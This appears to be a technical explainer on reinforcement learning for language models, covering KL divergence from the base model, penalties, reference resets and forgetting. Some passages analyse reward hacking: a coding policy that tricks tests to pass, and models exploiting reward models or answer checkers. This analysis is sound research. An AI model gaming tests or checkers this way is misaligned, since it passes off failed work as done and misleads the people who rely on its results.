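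The best split of operations also depends on their price. Suppose an RL operation costs five times as much as a pretraining operation because generation uses chips inefficiently. Doubling compute in either stage still brings the same gain as before, so the rule for the best split now applies to spending. If RL's best share was 28% of operations when prices were equal, it becomes 28% of spending, which buys only about 7% of total operations. The chess result is therefore easier to compare with disclosures in GPU-hours or dollars than with estimates in operations.

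DeepSeek's disclosed budgets were 3.7% of the total for R1-Zero and a little over 9% for all of V3.2's post-training. Both are below the 20% to 28% range from the chess experiments, while Cursor's may be well above it. The small experiments can't show which developer is closer to the best split. They better support the more modest claim that RL should get a growing share once the base model is good enough to learn from it, and that strong pretraining is still necessary with a larger RL budget.

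## How far a reward requires the policy to move

As RL takes a larger share of the compute budget, training can move the policy further from the base model. Reaching a given higher reward requires only a minimum amount of movement, and for a pass-or-fail reward this minimum has an exact formula. Training can go well beyond it, because policies with the same pass rate can be at very different distances from the base model.

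### The minimum distance

Take one prompt. The base model succeeds on it with probability $p$ and the trained policy with probability $q$. Let $P$ and $Q$ be their distributions over whole outputs, with $P^+$ and $Q^+$ covering only the successful outputs and $P^-$ and $Q^-$ only the failures. A successful output $y$ has probability $q\,Q^+(y)$ under the policy and $p\,P^+(y)$ under the base model, so the logarithm of their ratio is $\ln(q/p)$ plus $\ln\big(Q^+(y)/P^+(y)\big)$. Treating failures in the same way and averaging over the policy's outputs gives

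$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)=q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}+q\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q^+\|P^+)+(1-q)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q^-\|P^-).$$

A KL divergence is never negative, so the last two terms can only add to the distance. The minimum is therefore

$$q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Denser ≠ Better* that exactly one policy achieves this minimum. It multiplies the probability of every successful output by $q/p$ and that of every failure by $(1-q)/(1-p)$, so the relative probabilities within each group stay the same as in the base model.

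The smallest policy change that raises the success rate from 20% to 90% multiplies the probability of each successful response by 4.5 and that of each failed response by one-eighth. The KL divergence from the original policy is then $0.9\ln 4.5+0.1\ln 0.125$, or 1.15 nats. Raising the success rate from one in a million to 50% takes at least 6.2 nats.

| Base model's success rate | Policy's success rate | Minimum KL divergence (nats) |
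|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 1.15 |
| 20% | 100% | 1.6 |
| One in a million | 50% | 6.2 |
| One in a million | 100% | 13.8 |
| One in a billion | 50% | 9.7 |

The minimum distance the policy must move from the base model depends only on the success rates of the two. On a fixed set of tasks, this minimum stops growing once the policy's success rate on each prompt stops changing. Even perfect success on a prompt requires only $-\ln p$ nats, where $p$ is the base model's success rate on that prompt. If a policy keeps moving away from the base model after its results on every prompt have levelled off, the reward doesn't require the further movement.

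The minimum distance rises slowly as a developer adds harder problems, as Cursor did for Composer 2.5. For a policy that ends up succeeding half the time, each tenfold drop in the base model's success rate adds only about 1.15 nats.

These distances are totals for a whole output. Spread over a 10,000-token rollout, 6.2 nats is about 0.0006 nats per token, but the necessary changes may be concentrated in a few places. For example, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, trained a small GPT-2 model to add numbers and then used RL to extend it to longer ones. Success depended on a few "critical tokens", where the model tended to treat the number as having fewer digits. An ordinary KL penalty often pulled the policy back to its old choices at those tokens. Weakening the penalty where the pretrained model was uncertain worked better.

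A short distance in nats can still be a large change in behavior. The nearest policy that always succeeds is the base model with its failures filtered out. If the base model succeeds once in a million attempts, the filtered policy always behaves in a way that was extremely rare for the base model.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

With the base model as the reference, the best policy under a KL penalty reweights each of the base model's outputs by $e^{r/\beta}$. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this as a Bayesian update of the base model. When the reward is 0 or 1, the formula is simplest in terms of odds:

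$$\frac{q}{1-q}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

At $\beta=0.1$, the reward makes the best policy's odds of success about 22,000 times the base model's. This raises a success rate of 20% to more than 99.9%, but a success rate of one in a million to only about 2%.

The best policy stops at 2% because going further would add more to the penalty than to the expected reward. Moving from 2% to 50%, for example, would add 0.48 to the expected reward and 0.60 to the penalty. A KL penalty therefore holds a policy back most on tasks that the base model almost never solves. The optimum is also sensitive to $\beta$, and lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.072 would move it to 50%.

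GRPO's way of computing advantages changes this calculation. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, shows that dividing by the standard deviation replaces the exponent $1/\beta$ with approximately

$$\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p_{\text{now}}(1-p_{\text{now}})}},$$

where $p_{\text{now}}$ is the current policy's success rate. The square root is never more than 0.5, so the exponent is at least $2/\beta$. At $\beta=0.1$, the odds of success rise by a factor of at least 485 million, enough to take a one-in-a-million success rate to 99.8%.

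However, the analysis assumes that the algorithm uses the exact success rate and doesn't clip its updates. In practice, only about one in 62,500 groups of 16 rollouts would contain a success on such a prompt. For tasks this hard, the lack of successes is usually a more immediate obstacle than the penalty.

Without a penalty, the best policy produces only the highest-scoring outputs. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward. They conclude that RL is a poor framework for fine-tuning language models and that developers should first choose a target distribution, then a way to approximate it. They acknowledge that their Bayesian account offers little guidance on settings such as $\beta$.

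With a pass-or-fail reward, all correct outputs get the same maximum score. Suppose the base model has a thousand equally likely correct solutions to a problem. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time gets the same average reward whether its correct outputs are spread evenly over all thousand solutions or are always the same one. Using only one adds 6.2 nats to the policy's distance from the base model, about as much as raising the success rate from one in a million to 50%.

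### Whether RL finds the nearest solution

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that on-policy RL favours the nearest of these equally good policies even without a KL penalty. The model learns from outputs that the current policy has just produced, so each update shifts probability towards successes that were already fairly likely under that policy. Supervised fine-tuning can instead pull the model towards examples it would almost never have produced.

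Shenfeld and colleagues analyze a mathematical version of training that alternates between two steps. The first keeps only the current policy's successful outputs, which gives the always-successful distribution nearest to that policy. The second adjusts the policy to match that distribution as closely as possible. They prove that repeating these steps leads to the always-successful policy nearest to the starting point, among those the model can represent. The proof requires nearly exact matching and a set of possible policies with a particular mathematical form that neural networks generally lack.

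Real updates take small steps instead of matching the successful outputs exactly, and this can change the result. The coding model in the earlier example starts with proper solutions in 20% of attempts and tricks that fool the tests in 2%. The nearest policy with a 90% pass rate would keep this ten-to-one ratio and cheat in about 8% of attempts. With the simple training equation from that example, the ratio grows to about 52 to one by the time the pass rate reaches 90%, and the model cheats in less than 2% of attempts.

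This policy is only 0.04 nats beyond the minimum of 1.06, so the argument is nearly right about total distance. But those 0.04 nats correspond to an almost fivefold difference in how often the model cheats. A rare behavior can become much more or less common with little effect on KL divergence.

### Experiments with RL and supervised fine-tuning

To test the argument, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on maths, science questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model to pick up a can. They compared RL, without a KL penalty, to supervised fine-tuning under dozens of settings and measured how well each model kept its earlier abilities. As RL improved performance on the new task, scores on unrelated tests hardly changed. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar performance on the new tasks but lowered the other scores, most sharply after training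 on maths.

The team used a much smaller network to study why. The network saw a handwritten digit and had to name any digit of the same parity, so for a 4 it could answer 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. It had also learned to classify pictures of clothing, and the researchers measured how much of that ability it lost. The KL divergence between the original and trained networks on the digit task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71% in the language models. These results use the divergence with the base model first, the reverse of the order in the formulas above.

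For the digit task, the researchers could also calculate which perfect set of answers was nearest to the starting policy. Supervised fine-tuning on those answers caused less forgetting than RL did. RL therefore probably got closer to the nearest solution than ordinary supervised fine-tuning did, without reaching it.

Another comparison tested whether RL's advantage came from learning from failures. A version of RL that learned only from its own successes behaved much like GRPO, while a method that learned from both good and bad outputs written by other models behaved more like supervised fine-tuning. This supports the explanation that RL's advantage comes from on-policy data.

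Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion with Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models of up to 8 billion parameters. RL caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, and in most cases removing the KL penalty made little difference. Supervised fine-tuning also caused much less forgetting when the researchers generated new examples from the current model at the start of each pass through the data, but not when they generated examples only once, from the initial model.

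Chen, Razin and colleagues also found a case in which RL causes more forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. In a simplified model, they represented old knowledge and a new task as two separate peaks in a distribution. When the policy could have only one peak, RL moved it to the new task and lost slightly more of the old knowledge than supervised fine-tuning did. When the policy could have two peaks, RL moved one and left the other nearly unchanged. They think the second case is closer to a real language model, but the first case shows that on-policy training doesn't always protect old abilities.

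These experiments show that RL moves a model less than supervised fine-tuning does for a similar gain, but not that a long RL run leaves the model close to its base. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know whether their results hold for frontier models, and that they didn't study RL on outputs from older policies. Large runs such as ScaleRL's use slightly outdated outputs, but training still worked when examples were refreshed only once per pass, which suggests that a short delay does little harm.

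### Diversity under a KL penalty

A KL penalty can preserve a variety of correct solutions that RL might otherwise lose. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) study this in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, using a model that must find a path through a network of points. The model receives a start and a destination, writes the points along a route, and gets a reward of 1 if the route is valid.

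They assume that the model's choice of the next point depends only on the current point and the destination. Let $b_k$ be the base model's probability of choosing point $k$ next, and $v_k$ the probability that a route through $k$ turns out to be valid. With a penalty of strength $\lambda$, they prove that training can settle only where each option's probability $\pi_k$ is either zero or satisfies

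$$\pi_k\propto b_k\,e^{v_k/\lambda}.$$

This has the same form as the penalised optimum, with the chance of eventual success in place of the reward. If two options are equally likely to lead to a valid route and neither's probability has dropped to zero, they keep the relative probabilities they had in the base model. The policy therefore continues to use several routes.

The same formula limits accuracy, because a good option that the base model rarely chose gets only a limited boost and bad options keep some probability. In experiments with a one-layer transformer, stronger penalties produced more varied routes but lower accuracy on the training problems. Wang, Shen and colleagues conclude that the penalty helps when the base model is already fairly capable but can limit how much a weak one improves.

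### What can push the policy further than required

Random sampling can move a policy even when there is no more reward to gain. Wang, Shen and colleagues prove that, without a penalty, the variety of routes keeps falling on average after the model stops making mistakes. Once every route earns a reward of 1, an update raises the score of the option the model happened to sample and lowers the others. These changes cancel out on average, but over many updates the scores still drift apart and the probabilities become less even. In the experiment, the model eventually wrote only one route for each start and destination, and its accuracy on new pairs fell.

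The proof covers an algorithm that uses the raw reward. GRPO would avoid this drift because its advantages are all zero when every rollout succeeds. But on prompts with both successes and failures, chance still affects which correct solutions GRPO reinforces.

Shared weights can also move a policy further than the reward requires. The minimum distance is calculated as if training could change the answers to one prompt without affecting any others. But a neural network uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on maths can change answers to unrelated questions, for which the required distance is zero. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that safety and helpfulness scores fell as fine-tuning on other tasks moved models further from their starting points, and that larger models lost less. Shenfeld and colleagues, however, found that the trade-off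 between new and old abilities in supervised fine-tuning was the same at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

A flawed reward can require the policy to move further than the intended task does. If a reward model keeps giving higher scores to stranger text, the policy has to keep moving to raise its score, even after the text has stopped getting better. A program that checks answers usually has a maximum score, which limits this problem. But Mroueh notes that earlier work found models exploiting such checkers too when the KL penalty was weak.

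Flaws in a checker can also make the nearest solution a bad one. Suppose a base model solves a hard coding problem properly once in 100,000 attempts and tricks the tests once in 100. The nearest policy that passes 90% of the time is 3.8 nats away, and nearly all its passes come from cheating. A preference for nearby solutions therefore favours cheating in this case, since solving the problem properly 90% of the time would take at least 10 nats.

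When the training tasks change, the policy can keep habits that the new tasks don't require. Suppose the base model answers in prose 90% of the time and with a table 10% of the time. If the first tasks accept only tables, the policy has to move 2.3 nats to use them every time. If developers then switch to tasks that accept either format, the required distance for the choice of format falls to zero, but the policy may keep using tables because the reward doesn't favor prose. RL may find solutions near the current policy at each stage and still finish further from the base model than necessary.

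Wang, Zhao and colleagues trained models on maths, science, tool use and coding in turn. GRPO without a KL penalty changed the models little, and they finished above their starting scores in every category. The researchers compared this with self-distillation, in which a copy of the model that sees extra information, such as a correct solution, guides the model's choice of each token. Self-distillation raised the maths score from 33% to 56%, but the score fell back to 34% by the end of training. Tool-use accuracy fell from 49% before training to 10%.

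Self-distillation and GRPO both trained the model on its own outputs, so on-policy data alone doesn't keep a model close to its starting point. According to the paper, the guiding copy in self-distillation may favour one way of reasoning or formatting an answer when many others would succeed equally often, which moves the model further from its starting point without improving results. The learning rate was also ten times higher for self-distillation than for GRPO, which probably accounts for some of the difference. GRPO's good result comes from only about 170 training steps across the four tasks, compared with 7,400 in ScaleRL's longest run.

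## Whether the policy keeps moving away from the base model in long runs

On a fixed set of tasks, how far the policy must move from the base model to earn its reward stops growing once its pass rates settle, but training can move it further than that. Developers could check by plotting KL divergence from the base model against RL steps, and RL software commonly logs a KL figure. Few of these curves are public, though, and the same run's curve can rise or stay flat depending on how the developer calculates the divergence.

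### What a divergence curve measures

The divergence for a whole output is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over outputs that the policy writes:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. Training logs often give the average per token instead. A divergence of 0.05 nats per token adds up to 500 nats over a 10,000-token rollout.

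Suppose that rollouts grow from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens during a run, while the divergence per token falls from 0.05 to 0.02 nats. The divergence over the whole output still doubles, from 100 to 200 nats. The minimum distance and the formula for the best penalised policy both refer to this whole-output divergence.

The direction of the divergence can matter just as much. If a base model answers in prose 99.9% of the time and with a table 0.1% of the time, and RL reverses these proportions, the divergence is 6.9 nats in both directions. If training continues until the policy writes prose only once in a million answers, the divergence with the policy first stays at 6.9 nats, because the policy was already using tables nearly every time. The divergence with the base model first doubles to 13.8 nats, because the policy now gives the base model's usual answer a thousand times less often.

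The effect of a KL penalty depends on which model comes first in the divergence. *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) argues that the usual penalty, with the policy first, stops a model from exploring solutions that the reference model rarely produces. Putting the reference model first allows more exploration.

Researchers also must choose which text to compare the models on. If they use the policy's own outputs, the text changes during the run along with the probabilities. A fixed set of base-model outputs avoids that, but it can't show how the probabilities change for text that only the trained policy writes.

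Some KL divergence curves compare two copies of the policy rather than the policy and the base model. *Step-GUI Technical Report* (2025), about a model that operates graphical interfaces, plots the divergence between the copy that generates rollouts and the copy that the algorithm updates. This divergence falls during RL, which means that the two copies agree more closely. That is good for stability, but both copies could still be moving away from the base model.

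Developers cannot sum over every possible output, so they estimate the divergence by averaging $\ln(\pi/\pi_0)$ over a sample of outputs, which adds noise. In the earlier example, the model's success rate on a question rises from 25% to 75%, a true divergence of 0.55 nats. Each correct sample contributes 1.10 and each wrong one −1.10. About one in twenty batches of four samples contains at least three wrong answers and gives a negative estimate, although the true divergence cannot be negative.

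Many developers therefore use an estimator that John Schulman proposed in 2020. With $r=\pi_0/\pi$, it averages $r-1-\ln r$, which in this example is 0.43 for a correct sample and 0.90 for a wrong one. The average is still right, and no sample is negative. But $r$ becomes enormous when the policy generates text that is now very unlikely under the policy but was not under the starting model. Another estimator averages $\tfrac12(\ln r)^2$, which in this example is 0.60 for every sample, about 10% too high.

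Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) recommend calculating the exact KL divergence over the whole vocabulary at each position of a sampled text, instead of using only the sampled token. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, they prove that this is never noisier than the plain estimate. When they fine-tuned GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, it gave the most stable results of the methods tested, while Schulman's estimator sometimes had unbounded variance. A spike in a published KL curve may therefore come from a few unusual tokens rather than a sudden change in the policy.

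### The square root of KL divergence

The habit of measuring RL by its distance from the starting model owes much to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI. They studied how far a developer can optimise a reward model before the outputs get worse. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, then optimised language models against the smaller models.

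The smaller model's score kept rising with optimisation, while the gold score rose and then fell. Writing $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_0)}$, they fitted the gold score under RL as

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants for a given reward model (this $\beta$ is not the penalty strength). With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.4$, the gold score peaks at $d=4.5$, or 20 nats, and is back where it began at about 150 nats.

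The square root of the KL divergence, $d$, is a natural unit because the divergence grows with the square of a small change in the policy. If a policy moves steadily in one direction, doubling the number of steps doubles $d$ and quadruples the divergence. Gao and colleagues saw roughly this pattern in RL without a KL penalty. A run that advances steadily on a plot of $d$ can therefore appear to accelerate on a plot of KL divergence.

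Best-of-$n$ sampling generates $n$ outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. Its divergence from the base model is about $\ln n-(n-1)/n$, which is only 5.9 nats for a thousand samples. In a comparison with best-of-$n$, RL moved the policy much further for a similar gain, so distance alone didn't determine how much a model had improved.

When a program checks the answers, there is less reason to expect true performance to peak at some distance from the base model and then fall. Outputs are also much longer now. Spread over a 10,000-token rollout, 20 nats is 0.002 nats per token, so developers can't infer much about a long piece of reasoning from a distance that mattered for short answers. But Shenfeld and colleagues found a link between divergence and forgetting, so developers have a reason to measure divergence even when the reward is reliable.

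### What developers do with the KL penalty

Since 2025 many developers have dropped the penalty for reasoning models. *DAPO* justifies this by noting that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning can move far from its starting distribution, so there is no point in holding it there. Mistral argued similarly for its Magistral model in 2025 and added that the reference model wasn't worth the compute it used. MiniMax also trained its M1 model without a penalty, as did Meta's team for ScaleRL.

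Later recipes vary in how strong they make the penalty. For V3.2, DeepSeek adjusted it by subject and found that a weak penalty, or none, could work better for maths. NVIDIA's *Stage 2*, a guide to the RL stage for its Nemotron Nano 3 model, sets the penalty to zero. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) and *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) also train without one. The second paper cites earlier evidence that the penalty can hurt when the reward is exact.

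*DAPO*'s argument against a KL penalty may depend on where RL starts. It started from a base model that solved almost none of the AIME problems in its test, so the policy had to change a lot. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report from NVIDIA, accepts the argument for base models but not for a model that has already learned to reason through fine-tuning. In its experiments with such a model, entropy collapsed early under GRPO without the penalty, and a small penalty slowed the collapse.

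*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that setting the penalty to zero removes the base model from the objective. The algorithm still limits each update, however. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) shows that GRPO-style clipping keeps the divergence between consecutive policies small even without a penalty, and confirms this in a DAPO run.

Limiting the size of each update does not limit the total change. Suppose each update moves the policy by 0.0000001 nats per token. If a thousand updates all push in the same direction, the total is about a million times as large, or 0.1 nats per token. If they push in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel and the total is about 0.0001. The distance after a long run therefore depends heavily on whether its updates keep pushing in the same direction.

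### ProRL and its resets

NVIDIA's ProRL, short for prolonged RL, is a well-documented example of a long run with a KL penalty. The penalty coefficient was 0.0001, a tenth of R1-Zero's. The team started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned to reason by imitating R1's outputs, and trained it on about 136,000 problems in maths, coding, science, logic and instruction following. A standard step used 256 prompts with 16 rollouts each.

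Training took about 16,000 GPU-hours on 32 Nvidia H100 chips, or roughly three weeks. *Scaling Up RL* mentions training over "hundreds of thousands of steps", but NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* gives 2,000 for the first version. The smaller number fits the hardware better because it allows 15 minutes per step to write and check more than 4,000 rollouts, while 200,000 steps would allow only nine seconds each.

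The team trained in eight consecutive runs and changed the recipe as problems appeared:

- Run 1 improved the model but became unstable near the end. When the team tried extending it, scores on competitive programming problems dropped sharply.
- Run 2 used the same settings after a reset of the reference model, and scores began to rise again.
- Run 3 added instruction-following tasks. It ended when the model started repeating its answers and failing to stop.
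- Runs 4 and 5 penalised outputs that didn't end properly, until progress slowed.
- Runs 6 and 7 doubled the number of rollouts per prompt to 32 and included two more resets.
- Run 8 went back to 16 rollouts and doubled the length limit to about 16,000 tokens.

A reset replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy. In the first version of ProRL, the team also cleared the running averages that the optimizer uses to set the size of each weight update. They introduced resets because the KL term could come to dominate the loss as the policy moved away from the reference, which shrank the updates. In some runs, progress stalled just as the measured divergence spiked.

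*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover ProRL, generalises this account. According to the survey, standard RL with verifiable rewards stalls after a few hundred steps because the policy's divergence from a fixed reference model accumulates. That can't be the whole explanation, because ScaleRL's runs also levelled off, and they had no penalty for diverging from a reference model.

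It is also surprising that such a weak penalty could stop a run. At a divergence of 0.05 nats per token, a penalty strength of 0.0001 subtracts only 0.000005 per token, while advantages are typically around 1. This comparison understates the penalty's influence, because positive and negative advantages cancel across a batch while the penalty always pulls towards the reference model.

Spikes in the penalty's pull may matter more. *Scaling Up RL* used Schulman's estimator, under which the pull on a token is the penalty's strength multiplied by $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi-1$. If the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.1 and the policy gives it one in a million, the ratio is 100,000. At a penalty strength of 0.0001, the pull is then about 10, roughly ten times a typical advantage. The policy rarely writes such a token, but one may still appear in a training step, which can contain tens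 of millions of tokens. DeepSeek later corrected the estimator for V3.2 because it could give these tokens far too much weight.

*Scaling Up RL* reports that the finished model scored higher than its starting model in every category, with average gains of 14.7% in maths, 13.9% in coding, 25.1% in science, 18.1% in instruction following and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Part of the gain on logic puzzles came from formatting, because the starting model often put its answers in the wrong kind of brackets and got no credit for them.

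Run 2 is the clearest evidence that resets helped, since the team kept the rest of the set-up the same, but the reset also cleared the optimizer state. The second version of ProRL kept that state and still improved, which suggests that clearing it isn't essential. It ran for 3,000 steps and reset the reference every 200 to 500 steps, or sooner if the divergence spiked or validation scores stalled. NVIDIA reports that both pass@1 and pass@k rose over thousands of steps.

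Resets did not prevent another plateau. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) continued training the 3,000-step model in separate runs with the usual 16 rollouts per prompt and with 512.

| Continued training | Extra steps | Hours | Maths | Code | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 16 rollouts per prompt | 535 | 134 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 512 rollouts per prompt | 107 | 98 | 62.62 | 53.31 | 62.71 |
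| 512 rollouts per prompt | 191 | 174 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

With 16 rollouts, 535 more steps added less than one point in any category, but with 512 rollouts the model passed those scores in less time. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that an update can accidentally lower the probability of correct tokens the policy didn't sample, and that this effect shrinks as the number of rollouts grows. The gains from using 512 rollouts were small, about 1 to 2 points, and the researchers tested no group sizes between 16 and 512. Even so, the result shows that this plateau came partly from the training method.

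The *BroRL* experiment doesn't show which version moved the policy further from the base model, because it mainly compares test scores. The number of steps is a poor substitute for distance, since each step with 512 rollouts used a batch eight times as large and a learning rate almost three times as high, scaled with the square root of the batch size.

### Why a reset hides distance

A reset makes the reference model identical to the policy, so the plotted divergence drops to zero. The policy doesn't change, so it is still as far from the base model as before.

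Suppose a policy starts with a 20% success rate on some problem and always reaches a higher rate with the smallest possible KL divergence from its reference model. Raising the rate to 60% takes 0.38 nats. If the developer then resets the reference to the current policy and training continues to 90%, the measured KL restarts at zero and rises to 0.23 nats. The policy is now 1.15 nats from the starting model, nearly twice the sum of the two peaks, because the KL divergences of successive stages don't generally add up to the total. A reader who saw only the second curve might wrongly conclude that the policy had stayed close to the starting model.

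Resets also weaken the penalty over time. If each stage reaches its best penalised policy, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ applies again after every reset. With the same reward throughout, the policy after $n$ stages is

$$\pi_n(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\,n\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

If the reference is reset to the latest policy after each of $n$ stages, and each stage finds the best policy for the same reward under a penalty of strength $\beta$, the final policy is the best one for a penalty of strength $\beta/n$ measured from the original model. Ten stages at 0.1 therefore allow as much movement as one at 0.01. The penalty limits how far the policy can move in each stage, but the total movement has no fixed limit over a long series of resets. DeepSeek also replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps when training R1-Zero, so that run's penalty didn't tie the final model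 to the base model either.

The two approaches have the same ideal endpoint but can behave differently in practice. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared resets with a schedule that kept the original reference and reduced the penalty to $\beta/i$ in stage $i$. The schedule did better than a fixed penalty, but resets did better still. The paper's explanation is that a reset keeps the policy near a region where the reward model has already proved reliable. This experiment used a learned reward model, so resets might not have the same advantage when a program checks the answers.

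A curve that begins at the start of ProRL's RL training also leaves out some of the distance from the pretrained model. ProRL's first reference was a distilled model, and training it to imitate R1's outputs had already moved it away from the pretrained one. That earlier move may have been much larger than the one RL made. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, found that distillation and supervised fine-tuning changed models' weights 10 to 100 times as much as RL did.

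### Whether the movement is linear

Several researchers have tracked the weights directly, which avoids the problems of estimating KL divergence. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) saved copies of models during RL and fitted a straight line to each weight's value over time. They measured the fit with $R^2$, the share of a weight's variation that the line accounts for. Across 12 RL set-ups, with models of 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, the median $R^2$ ranged from 0.73 to 0.87. Their own training runs used no KL penalty.

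They also had the starting models write solutions to AIME problems and measured how the log-probability of each token in these fixed solutions changed during RL. Linear fits to these changes had a median $R^2$ between 0.73 and 0.84. The changes were most linear for the tokens whose probabilities changed most. The probabilities of tokens in routine calculations changed little.

Supervised fine-tuning gave a median $R^2$ of 0.43 for the weights. This is about what a random walk would give, since a path with no preferred direction averages roughly 0.44 when fitted against time. The comparison with RL isn't entirely fair, because the fine-tuning run used different data and a learning rate 1,000 times higher. But the RL figures are well above the random-walk level, so RL's updates seem to keep pushing in a similar direction, which would make their effects accumulate.

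Wang, Liu and colleagues attribute this to the noise in RL's training signal. Because good and bad tokens in a rollout share the same advantage, most of the detail in each update cancels out over many steps, leaving only the most common features of successful rollouts. When the researchers added noise to supervised fine-tuning, its median $R^2$ rose from 0.43 to 0.58. They also offer a proof, but it assumes that the weights stay near their starting values, and its guarantee weakens as the weights move away, so it is weak evidence about very long runs.

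$R^2$ can be high even when a policy is slowing down. For example, if a weight slows throughout a run until it has covered 95% of the distance to its final value and is moving at a twentieth of its original speed, a straight line fitted to its path has an $R^2$ of 0.88. This is higher than any of the medians that Wang, Liu and colleagues report. Their results are good evidence that weights keep a fairly constant direction, but they are also compatible with a policy that has almost stopped moving.

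Extrapolation provides a better test. The researchers extended the line between the weights at steps 0 and 300 and tested the resulting models on AIME. Scores rose until the extrapolation reached about step 900, then fell. The researchers also alternated 20 steps of RL with 100 steps of extrapolation. After 180 RL steps, this method matched the score of 1,100 steps of ordinary RL. The early direction was thus useful for hundreds of steps, but the model needed periodic RL to correct it.

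Cai and colleagues make a related claim about a small part of the weight change. They split the change in each weight matrix into simple components and kept only the largest. Adding just this component to the starting model recovered about 99% of RL's improvement in reasoning on average, and its path looked smooth and nearly straight, with an average $R^2$ of 0.91. But the main fit relates the component's direction to the model's accuracy, not to the number of steps. It also leaves out the component's size, so it can't show whether the weights were still moving at a constant rate.

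The KL curve can also flatten while the policy keeps moving steadily. Suppose a policy starts with a success rate $q$ of 25%, and its log-odds of success, the logarithm of $q/(1-q)$, rise by 1 every 100 steps. Its divergence from the starting policy is 0.12 nats after 100 steps, 0.47 after 200, 0.86 after 300 and 1.12 after 400. After 800 steps it is 1.38, just below its limit of 1.39. The curve flattens because the policy already succeeds almost every time, even though the log-odds are still rising at the same rate.

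A flat curve can therefore have several causes. With a fixed reference and a constant penalty, the best policy is a limited distance from the reference, so the curve should level off somewhat. A flat curve can also mean that RL has barely begun to work. *Closing the Loop* (2026), which studies language models that pass text through the same layers several times, reports a successful run on primary-school maths in which KL divergence rose from 0.013 to 0.084. A run on harder maths reached only 0.003, and four runs with a very low learning rate ended near 0.0002. The paper suggests treating such low values as an early warning that a run is unlikely to improve the model.

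There is less direct evidence that the policy stops moving away from the base model when RL has no penalty. *The Path Not Taken* cites Shenfeld and colleagues, among others, for the claim that even the final policy stays close to its starting point, but none of their runs lasted thousands of steps.

### The published curves

The table lists the measurements of divergence and weight change described above for RL with verifiable rewards. A dash means no figure is available here.

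| Source | Model | RL steps | KL penalty | What the curve measures | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Scaling Up RL* | 1.5B, distilled | About 2,000 over eight runs | 0.0001, with resets | KL from the latest reference model | Rises with spikes, returns to zero at resets |
| *Closing the Loop*, successful run | Looped model | — | — | KL from the reference model | Rises from 0.013 to 0.084 |
| *Closing the Loop*, harder maths | Looped model | — | — | KL from the reference model | Reaches only 0.003 |
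| *Closing the Loop*, low learning rate | Looped model | 94–421 | — | KL from the reference model | Stays near 0.0002 |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | 1.5B–32B | Up to 1,200 in score comparisons | None in their own runs | Individual weights | Nearly linear |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | 1.5B–32B | Up to 1,200 in score comparisons | None in their own runs | Log-probabilities of fixed text | Nearly linear |
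| Cai and colleagues | 7B–32B | — | — | Direction of the largest part of the weight change | Nearly linear |
| *The Path Not Taken* | DAPO run | — | None | KL between successive policies | Stays within a limit |
| *Step-GUI Technical Report* | Interface-operating model | — | — | KL between rollout and training copies | Falls |

All but the last two rows measure distance from the starting model. Among these, the successful run in *Closing the Loop* shows the clearest rise in KL divergence, and the weights provide the strongest evidence that the policy keeps moving. None of the curves shows an unpenalised policy settling at a fixed distance after thousands of steps.

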